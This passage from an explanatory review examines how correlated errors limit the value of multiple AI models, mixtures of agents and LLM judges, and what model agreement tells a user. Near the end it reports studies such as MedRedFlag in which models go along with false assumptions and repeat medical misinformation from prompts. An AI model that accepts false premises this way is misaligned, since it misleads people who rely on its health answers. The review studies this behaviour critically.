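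The paper derives the predicted levelling off from a separate assumption, that the information needed to answer a question consists of independent pieces and that each effective channel reveals any given piece with probability α. The expected share of information still missing after K channels is then at most (1 − α)^K. If α is 0.3, the expected share revealed is at least 30% with one channel, 51% with two, 76% with four and 94% with eight.

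The curve flattens because Yang and colleagues assume that each channel has a constant, independent chance of revealing each piece of information, so later channels increasingly repeat what earlier ones revealed. The flattening is therefore not evidence that language models behave this way. In their model, a channel can miss information but cannot supply false information, so agents never share a misleading belief. The derivation does not connect the K in the formula to K*, which measures similarity between texts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are idealised and that K* does not directly measure task-relevant information.

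The experiments still support the observation that adding more identical agents soon stops improving answers. Correlated errors are enough to explain this, since the Kish formula already puts a ceiling on the benefit of adding agents whose errors are correlated.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

In a mixture of agents, several models each write an answer, and an aggregator model reads them all and writes the final one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mixture of open-source models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. The score is the share of instructions for which a GPT-4-based judge prefers the system's response to a reference response, with a correction for length.

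Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether mixing models improves the final answer. They gave the aggregator either one answer from each of six models or six answers from the strongest, WizardLM-2-8x22B. It scored 59.1% with the six models' answers and 65.7% with WizardLM's six answers. On its own, WizardLM scored 53.1%, while the other five models scored between 25% and 44%. In this case, mixing meant replacing five of the best model's answers with answers from much weaker models.

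In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used three models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. They compared 13 mixtures of these models with six answers from whichever model was best at each task. The same general model was the aggregator throughout.

| Test | Best model, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Best model, six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
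| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. The aggregator was much weaker than the specialists on these tests, so it probably discarded some right answers. On MATH, it lowered accuracy even when all six answers came from the specialist. When the specialist aggregated its own answers, accuracy rose to 69.8%, barely above that of its single answer.

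The comparison assumes that the user knows which model is best for each task. Li and colleagues also pooled the three tests and repeated one model throughout, regardless of which test a question came from. The coding specialist, which had the best overall average, then scored 59.7%. Two of the thirteen mixtures did better, by at most 0.35 points.

To separate the effects of quality and diversity, they varied the mixture and the temperature, which gave about 70 combinations for each test. They then fitted a linear equation:

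final accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

Quality is the average accuracy of the six proposers, and diversity is the average Vendi score of their answers. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the test, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for diversity. Diversity therefore helped when quality stayed the same, but adding a weaker model usually changed both. The relative size of the two effects also depends on the models in the study. Their accuracy on CRUX ranged from 28% to 50%, so one standard deviation in quality was probably a large change. Among models of similar strength, quality would vary less and diversity might matter more.

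However, Li and colleagues also tested two models of nearly equal strength on MMLU. Final accuracy was 69.0% with six answers from Qwen2-7B, 70.7% with three from each model, and 71.3% with six from Llama-3.1-8B. In a further test, adding Llama answers after 30 from Qwen raised accuracy by about 2 points. Li and colleagues cite this as a benefit of diversity between models, but the gain may have come from Llama's answers rather than from the combination, since Llama's answers alone had led to higher accuracy than Qwen's in the first test.

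These findings are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because Yang's main comparison is between a mixture and the average of its members, while Li's is between a mixture and its best member. As with the temperature forecasts, a mixture can beat the average and still lose to the best. Someone who knows which model is strongest on their kind of question should therefore try running it several times before adding others. For someone who doesn't know, a mixture of similarly capable models reduces the risk of relying on a poor one.

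### Training agents to differ

Training can make agents both more varied and more accurate, so diversity can get too much credit for better answers. Shernazarov and colleagues separated these effects in their emotion-detection study. In addition to the untrained groups, they used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to train three versions of each base model: a generalist, one focused on ambiguous texts and one focused on contrasts between similar cases. The table shows scores out of 100 for groups of three agents that voted.

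| Group | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agents with the same prompt | 40.7 | 44.6 |
| Three copies of one trained agent | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Three specialists at the same temperature | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Three specialists at a lower temperature | 52.8 | 52.9 |

Training alone added 9.4 points with Qwen and 4.5 with Llama, while making the trained agents different from each other added only 1.5 and 0.8. One Llama specialist scored 53.5 alone, higher than the three specialists scored by voting together.

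For the untrained Qwen agents, the selection rule mattered more than variety in the prompts. Following the most confident agent instead of the majority added 3.7 points when the prompts were the same. Under that rule, varying the prompts added only another 0.7 points.

Varied prompts also could not make up for poor knowledge of a language. In Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the untrained Qwen groups detected no emotion in about 97% of texts, whether or not their prompts differed. The trained specialists raised the score for that language from about 2 with varied prompts to 19, which is still low.

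The better arrangement depended on whether the agents were trained specialists. Untrained agents did better in a chain, where each could revise the previous answer, than in parallel, by 3.2 to 4.4 points with Qwen and 1.3 to 2.5 with Llama. Trained specialists did better in parallel with Qwen, by 2.8 points, and about equally well in both arrangements with Llama. In the Qwen chain, the second specialist changed 2.5% of the first one's decisions from wrong to right, but 3.5% from right to wrong. With Llama, the figures were 1.1% and 2.5%. The researchers had trained the later specialists to correct mistakes, and suggest that these specialists also need training in when to leave an answer unchanged.

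## How independent are the errors of different AI models?

### Asking the same model again

Running the same model again may add almost nothing, though it is the easiest way to get a second opinion. Zhang and Martinez tested seven models that anyone can download, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The newest, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 26B, came out in 2026. Each model judged whether 150 answers to reasoning questions matched the reference answers, and about half of them did. It judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7.

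The correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Further repetition would barely help. For Gemma 3 1B with the standard prompt, increasing the judgments from ten to twenty would raise the effective number of independent judgments from 1.116 to 1.123.

A model can have a high correlation and still be an accurate judge. Under the standard prompt, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 4 26B both had a correlation of about 0.88, but Gemma 3 1B was right about 54% of the time and Gemma 4 26B about 95%. Both models mostly repeat their own answers, so running either one ten times gives a user little more information than running it once.

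The models were also poor at predicting where they would fail. One prompt asked them to rate the difficulty of each item. For four of the six models for which the comparison was possible, these ratings explained less than 15% of the excess variation behind the correlation.

Repetition may help more on arithmetic, where wrong answers can scatter, than on yes/no judgments like these.

### Different models, same wrong answers

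Running a different model should help more if different models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do, using models from early 2025 or before. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. Random choice among the wrong options would give about 13% and 33%, respectively. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the random rate.

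Some of these pairs are closely related models. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which adds image input to a version of the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. But the figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A user could not have known from the names that one model would be a poor check on the other's errors.

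Kim and colleagues then estimated how much features of a pair of models contributed to its match rate. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where information about architecture was often missing, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their match rate was about 13.5 points higher on HELM and about 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

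### Are better models more alike?

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with their chance-adjusted measure of similarity. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. On two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

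Goel and colleagues checked whether this trend could arise because strong models fail only on hard questions, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They also looked at Mamba, which has a different architecture from the transformer used in most language models, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

Faulty reference labels could also produce this trend, even if better models did not share more mistakes. Suppose that 3% of the labels on a four-option test point to a wrong option, and that two models err independently. If each model is truly wrong on 40% of questions, they give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is truly wrong on only 5%, that share rises to about 89%, because most of the questions where both are marked wrong are mislabelled ones that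 both answered correctly. The chance-adjusted similarity also rises, from 0.02 to 0.35.

The two studies are also not fully independent, because both used answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Their models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and none of the mixed panels described below includes a model released since mid-2026, so it is unclear whether the most capable current models have become more alike.

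### What happens when a judge shares the mistake

Shared errors matter most when one model marks another's work, because a judge that would make the same mistake is likely to approve it. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. Each model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

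Goel and colleagues had language models judge written answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the questions were multiple-choice, however, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The relationship was weaker for the larger judges.

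Models with different errors can also learn more from each other. In 180 training runs, Goel and colleagues trained a larger model on the answers of a smaller one that had already learned the task. On average, the larger model started at 75.1% accuracy, 4.1 points below its teacher, and gained 7.4 points, which put it ahead. It gained more on tasks where the two models' errors had been less similar, though much of that relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy.

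Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had independently ranked applicants at random and 75% if they had all used the same ranking. Not all of this exclusion is error, since accurate firms would also agree to reject an unsuitable applicant.

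### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli directly measured how such overlap affects a vote. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven companies, released between 2024 and late 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of events, and in RewardBench, they chose the better of two chatbot replies.

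| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. Most of the benefit came from the first few models. On MNLI, an average group of five was worth 1.96 votes, and the other four models added only 0.22.

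Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. On MNLI, the mean error correlation was 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them. The three most similar pairs were all of models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate model from each company reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

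All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that if the models' errors were independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. Nine independent models with the same average accuracy would all answer correctly on about 29 items in a thousand, whereas these nine all answered 290 correctly. The panel was right on 90.9% of the items with unanimous answers, compared with 63.1% of the items on which the models disagreed.

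### Attempts to recover the lost votes

Kohli repeated the MNLI test with reworded prompts, with the labels in reverse order, and at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0. The effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that the models share faulty lines of reasoning as well as faulty answers.

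Kohli also tried three ways of weighting the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without reference labels. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, and at best it closed about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the prediction that assumes independent errors. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy changed almost nothing. Giving less weight to models with correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

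Kohli concludes that the problem is the votes themselves, not the method of combining them. The table partly contradicts this, because giving all the weight to the best model is also a way of combining votes, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Finding that model requires labelled examples, as Kohli points out, but so did the accuracy-weighted method. That method probably gained so little because the models' accuracies were fairly close, which made their weights nearly equal.

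The models' mistakes also favoured the label "contradiction". The panel chose it for 51% of the MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, although it was the reference label for only 16.5% of all items. Kohli did not test whether a small labelled sample could correct this shared bias.

### Hard items or shared blind spots?

Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagree, which can miss items that are hard only for language models. A simple calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the nine models are interchangeable, each item has its own probability of misleading any of them, and these probabilities follow the kind of curve that Zhang and Martinez fitted to repeated judgments. With an average error rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.39, all nine models would be right on about 288 of 1,000 items and all wrong on about 47. At least five would be right on 71% of items.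 These figures are close to Kohli's data, in which all nine were right on 290 items and all wrong on 51, and the vote was right on 72.0%.

The panel's results are therefore close to what we would expect if some items were hard for language models in general and no two models shared a particular weakness. General difficulty cannot fully explain the results, because the error correlation varied widely between pairs, from 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.60 for Claude and Gemini. But the average correlation does not show that companies have copied each other or trained on the same mistakes.

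Human programmers produced a similar pattern decades ago. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs separately from the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same faults. Individual programs failed far less often than Kohli's models did, so a vote among them could still be useful despite their shared failures.

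### What counted as an error

Kohli's reference labels on MNLI are the most common human answers, so many have weak support. Only 179 of the 1,000 items had at least 80% agreement among people. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of items that divided people most, and only five from the third that divided them least. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer.

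The 9.1% error rate for unanimous answers therefore includes items on which the models sided with a sizeable human minority, so it does not measure how often nine models unanimously get a clear question wrong. Among the 334 items with the least human disagreement, all nine models were wrong on 1.5%.

RewardBench mostly avoids this problem because Kohli treats its labels as definite. The panel there was equivalent to just 1.99 independent votes. But it was wrong on only 7.3% of the items, so a few faulty labels could account for a noticeable part of the correlation.

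Kohli also estimates that ten human votes are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the three language tests. This corresponds to a mean error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. However, Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item from the pool of 100, so the votes don't come from a fixed group of ten people.

The larger problem is that the same pool also supplied the reference labels. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading is recorded as the correct answer. Their shared mistake is then not counted as an error, and a model that reads the sentence properly is marked wrong. The comparison can therefore show only that people depart from the human majority more independently than models do. To show that people's mistakes are more independent, a researcher would need questions whose answers were established some other way,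 and a fixed group of people who answered all of them.

### A panel that beat all its members

A panel can have few effective votes and still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models to check product descriptions at Amazon. Each model decided whether a description supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it, or did neither. Each model was given three prompts, which made 21 judges. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 and Mistral Large 3 from late 2025, and they judged 12,726 products in Spanish, French, Italian and German.

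The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, not much more than the figure for Kohli's nine judges. Their majority vote was still right on 95.2% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average judge.

In their results, changing the model made judges' errors more independent than changing the prompt did. Judges that used the same model with different prompts had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges that used different models. Two votes from one model were therefore equivalent to 1.31 independent votes, and two votes from different models to 1.49. Three different models with one prompt were also more accurate, averaging 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

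The panel's lead over its best member is less certain than it looks, because the panel helped to set the reference labels. A program had generated each product description to fit a preassigned label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, as it did for 88.9% of the products. An expert decided the rest. If the majority agreed with a wrong label, the panel's error was therefore counted as a correct answer.

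The team audited 400 of the accepted labels and estimated that 2.4% of them were wrong. These errors amount to about 2.1% of all products, so the panel's true accuracy is probably closer to 93%. If the best judge made the same mistakes as the panel, both scores fall equally and the panel's lead stays at about three points. The lead would disappear only if the best judge were right on roughly three quarters of the products where the panel and the generating program were both wrong. That is possible, but the panel probably did beat the best judge, by less than three points.

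The unanimous answers seemed much more reliable than Kohli's. The auditor found no errors in 100 accepted labels on which all 21 judges had agreed. But this sample included only cases where the judges also agreed with the program that had generated the product, so each label had support from outside the panel. The task may also have been clearer than Kohli's, since two experts agreed on 395 of the 400 audited labels.

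### Scores on a scale

Judges often give scores instead of choosing between labels, and their agreement about quality can then easily be mistaken for shared error. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied 13 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, that scored chatbot replies. The models' scores had a mean correlation of 0.49 on the HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3 tests and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. From these figures, the paper estimates that even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1.4 to 2.0 independent votes.

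That estimate treats all correlation between scores as a fault. Good replies should get high scores from every judge, so two perfect judges' scores would have a correlation of 1 with no errors.

Acharya and colleagues also calculated something closer to an error correlation. They recorded whether each judge's scores fell within a set distance of the reference scores, then correlated these records between judges. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the test and the distance, which makes three judges worth about 1.5 independent votes. On UltraFeedback, the reference scores came from GPT-4, so the correlation there measures the judges' tendency to depart from GPT-4 on the same items.

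The paper mainly proposes replacing the average score with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. This limits the damage when one judge malfunctions. The smallest model, for example, failed to produce readable scores for 33% of the items on HelpSteer 3, and the program recorded these failures as zeros. In one test on HelpSteer 2, the researchers corrupted 30% of the scores by setting each rating at random to the top or bottom of the scale. The typical error of three small judges was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. The method cannot help when most judges make the same mistake, because the median then lies among the mistaken scores.

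### Forecasts share the outcome

The highest error correlation between different companies' models comes from forecasting, but it is also the hardest to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

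Even ideal forecasters would have correlated errors under this definition. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 70% chance, each is off by 0.3 when it happens and by 0.7 when it doesn't. Over many such events, their errors have a correlation of 1.

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that every event has a 70% chance of happening, and that each forecaster predicts either 50% or 90%, independently and at random. Each forecaster's predictions vary around 70% with a variance of 0.04. The outcomes vary around 70% with a variance of 0.21, and this variation is part of every forecaster's error. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is therefore 0.21/(0.21 + 0.04), or 0.84, which is higher than the figure for the three models.

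Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported between human forecasters. The comparison is fair only if that research defined errors the same way and used similar yes/no events, which Spiro does not show.

Spiro was also concerned that the models might have seen some outcomes in their training text, and repeated the analysis without 154 suspicious questions. The mean correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. But this filter removed only questions that all three models had answered correctly with high confidence, so joint errors made up a larger share of the remaining questions.

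The same difficulty affects the résumé ratings that Kim and colleagues collected from 20 models. They measured each model's error against a human's rating, so any oddity in that rating enters every model's error. The estimated correlation between errors was 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If the human's ratings were typically off by 1.4 points and each model were independently off by 1 point, the correlation would still be about 0.67.

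A better test for forecasts would compare each model with a good estimate of the event's probability instead of the outcome. The Metaculus community's forecast is one candidate, since its mean squared error was 0.084, much lower than the models' 0.161 to 0.183. Its mistakes would still affect every model's measured error, but they should be much smaller than the gap between a probability and a yes-or-no outcome.

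In Spiro's data, all three models overestimated on average the chance that an event would happen, which is a clear sign of a shared mistake. The average overestimate was 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Chance is unlikely to explain errors this large, because random variation in the outcomes largely averages out over 568 questions. A correlation coefficient does not reflect this bias, because its formula subtracts each model's average error before comparing the models. Averaging the three forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

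## What does agreement tell someone who asks for a second opinion?

People who ask a second AI model the same question usually want to know how far to trust the first answer. How much the models' agreement should raise confidence in that answer depends on how accurate the models are and how strongly their errors are correlated.

### Two models that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. They agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68).

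If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6% of questions, and both are right on 73.6%. They agree on 87% of questions, and the shared answer is right 84% of the time. Agreement therefore raises the user's confidence by 4 points, from 80% to 84%, instead of the 14 points it would add if the errors were independent.

| Error correlation | Questions on which the models disagree | Shared answer right when they agree | First model's errors that disagreement exposes |
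|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 87% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 84% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 82% | 16% |

When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes/no question, each is right half the time, regardless of how correlated their errors are. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and because they are equally accurate overall, each is right in the same number of disagreements.

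Disagreement can therefore be the more useful signal. With a correlation of 0.6, agreement raises the user's confidence from 80% to 84%, while disagreement lowers it to 50%. Of 1,000 answers from the first model, 200 are wrong. A user who checks 128 answers at random will find about 26 errors, while one who checks the 128 answers on which the models disagree will find 64. Checking only those will still miss most of the errors, because the other 136 are in answers on which the models agree.

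A weak second model often disagrees with a correct answer. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 42% of questions. The stronger model is right in 86% of those cases, so the user is usually better off keeping its answer.

Users can estimate the correlation from their own records without knowing the right answers, as long as they have a fair idea of the models' accuracy. For two equally accurate models on yes/no questions,

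error correlation = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p))

where D is the share of questions on which they disagree and p is the accuracy of each. Disagreement on 13 of 100 questions gives a correlation of about 0.59 if the models are 80% accurate, but only 0.28 if they are 90% accurate.

### What disagreement reveals

Doctors sometimes disagree about a question, and a single model's answer may not show that. The Russian news report *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit tested six commercial models on 225 clinical scenarios. Each model answered every scenario three times, deciding whether a patient needed a particular test or treatment. The models recommended an unnecessary intervention in 5.4% of cases.

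Most of these mistakes concerned thyroid ultrasound and routine electrocardiograms. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology give conflicting advice on thyroid nodules smaller than 1 cm. In the same contested situations, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. At those rates, the two models would contradict each other in about three quarters of such cases if their answers were independent. Some of the supposed errors may follow the other professional body's guideline, which is useful for a patient to know.

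Asking a different model can also reveal an error that asking the same model again would miss. In *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral AI each judged nine fictional cases of possible medical malpractice five times. In a case about an amoxicillin allergy, an expert panel found a treatment mistake. Gemini found no fault in any of its five answers, so someone who only repeated the question to Gemini would have become more confident in the wrong answer. ChatGPT found a fault all five times and Mistral AI four times. But in a case about COVID-19, the panel found a treatment mistake and the three models found none in any of their 15 answers.

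Even very accurate models can share most of their errors. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* tested three models on 233 examination questions. GPT-5.1 missed 5, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 8 and Gemini 3 Pro missed 9. The paper's statistical tests compare two models using only the questions that exactly one of them missed. The results imply that GPT-5.1 shared four of its five errors with Claude and four with Gemini, although the paper concludes that the models' error patterns diverge significantly.

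The error correlation between GPT-5.1 and Claude is then about 0.62, close to the value in the example above. Both were right on 224 questions and both were wrong on four, so when they agreed, they were right at least 98.2% of the time. GPT-5.1 alone was right 97.9% of the time, so Claude's agreement added almost nothing. Only one model was right on five questions, and on four of those it was GPT-5.1. These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, but they show that agreement can be very reliable even when the second model contributes little.

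### Three models that agreed on "disputed"

Researchers at HSE University in St Petersburg tested whether agreement between chatbots is a good way to check health claims. They published the results in *Scientific Reports*, according to Naked Science's Russian news report *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации*. Ten models labelled 108 claims about vaccination, genetically modified food, fitness, alternative medicine and vitamins as true, false or disputed. Medical specialists helped set the reference labels. The team ran the test in Russian and English, with four sets of instructions and different temperatures, and collected about 90,000 judgments.

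The three strongest models gave the same verdict on 90 claims, and that verdict was wrong on 28 of them (31%). Kohli found a much lower error rate, 9.1%, when nine models were unanimous on a different task.

A vote by three models was right on 73 of 108 claims (67.6%). If these were the same three models in the same conditions, the vote was right on 62 of the 90 claims on which they agreed (69%) and 11 of the 18 on which they disagreed (61%). With only 18 disagreements, this difference could easily be due to chance, so a user could learn little about these claims from whether the models agreed.

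The verdict itself was more informative. Models chose "disputed" in almost 60% of their judgments, but only 26% of the claims had that label, so fewer than half of those verdicts can have been right. When models called a claim true or false, they were right 87% to 96% of the time.

The same pattern seems to hold for the unanimous errors. The Russian magazine Эксперт quotes Dmitry Beskromny, the founder of a communications agency, who says 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts called a claim "disputed" when the experts had labelled it true or false. He is an outside commentator, but his total matches the study's percentages. If his count is right, unanimous verdicts of "true" or "false" were right at least 94% of the time, but unanimous "disputed" verdicts were right at most 52% of the time, because the experts gave only about 28 claims that label.

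One of the claims was that a rosehip drink raises blood sugar. The experts labelled it false, but the models labelled it disputed, with the explanation that blood sugar might rise if someone added sugar or honey, which the claim didn't mention. The models seem to have shared a tendency to look for exceptions rather than a factual error about rosehips. The line between "false" and "disputed" is also partly a convention, so some of these errors may come from applying the labels more or less strictly.

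A user can reasonably trust agreement on a definite verdict more than agreement that a question is open. When two models both call a claim disputed, the user can ask each for the evidence on both sides. Forcing them to choose might not give 87% to 96% accuracy, because that figure covers only claims on which they chose to give a definite verdict.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three other models also beat the vote. But the average model scored only about 75%, so the vote would still help someone who didn't know which model to choose.

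At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of questions. The result is therefore no evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer but voting cannot recover it. Fifteen guesses would include the right answer on practically every yes/no question, but on only 79% of questions with ten options, so such a figure is hard to interpret without the number of options.

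The number of models that were right on each question is a better guide. On 27 questions, three or fewer of the 15 models were right, below the average of 3.75 that random guessing would produce. The other 278 questions make up 91% of the total, only slightly more than the share Gemini 3.1 Pro got right by itself.

Multiple-choice questions should make agreement more convincing, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different options. Suppose the two models in the example, each 80% accurate with an error correlation of 0.6, answer questions with four options and choose the same wrong option a third of the time when both err. When they agree, they are then right 94% of the time.

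In the law study, however, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, an agreed answer in the example would be right only 86% of the time, little better than on a yes/no question. The rate for pairs of models may be lower, because the 87% may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. That share would be high even by chance, since two models guessing among three wrong options would average 67%.

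Complete agreement was more reliable here than in the health study. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time, even if the models all chose the same wrong option on each of those five. The panel included weak models such as Command R, which scored 57.7%, and a question that even the weakest models get right is usually easy. But the models all agreed on only about a third of the questions.

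The five questions that every model missed also show why asking more models may not help. One concerned a resolution that the researchers had not supplied, so additional models without it would have been guessing too. Another depended on contested legal doctrine.

### Ask before showing the first answer

People often paste one model's answer into a second model and ask whether the answer is right. If the second model sometimes repeats the answer it was given, its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

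Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the second model is shown the first's answer, repeats it on a random 60% of questions and works out its own on the rest, both models are wrong on 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4%, or 13.6% of questions. An error correlation of 0.6 would produce the same rate of shared errors. An answer both models give is now right 84% of the time instead of 94%, even though neither model has become less accurate.

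Several experiments suggest that models go along with false statements in a prompt. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested four models on 100 health questions that contained false assumptions. GPT-5 pointed out at least one false assumption in 88 answers and gave some of the requested information as if the assumption were true in 73, so it did both in at least 61. A second model might likewise point out a mistake in the first answer and still build on the rest of it.

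Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which chatbots repeated and elaborated on false medical details. A short warning in the prompt meaningfully reduced the problem. Medical Brief reports that a later study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which used more than a million prompts, found that leading systems can repeat false health information when it is worded like realistic medical language. An AI model's mistaken answer is often worded this way.

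These experiments put false claims into prompts without presenting them as another model's answer, so they support the precaution only indirectly. Models might trust a displayed answer less if they know it came from another AI system. But the precaution takes almost no effort. The user can ask the original question in a new conversation, without including the first answer or hinting at it.

Leaving out the first answer doesn't help if the question is misleading. In *MedRedFlag*, Claude Opus 4.5 went along with a false assumption in 60 of the 100 questions and GPT-5 did so in 73, so both models did so on at least 33 of the same questions. Someone who asks how much rosehip drink it takes to raise blood sugar has already told both models that it does. A more neutral question would be what effect the drink has, if any.

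After both models have answered, showing them each other's work can help, since side-by-side comparison worked best in the OPPO team's experiment. If the answers conflict, the user can ask which fact or step accounts for the difference, then check it elsewhere.

### Use different evidence

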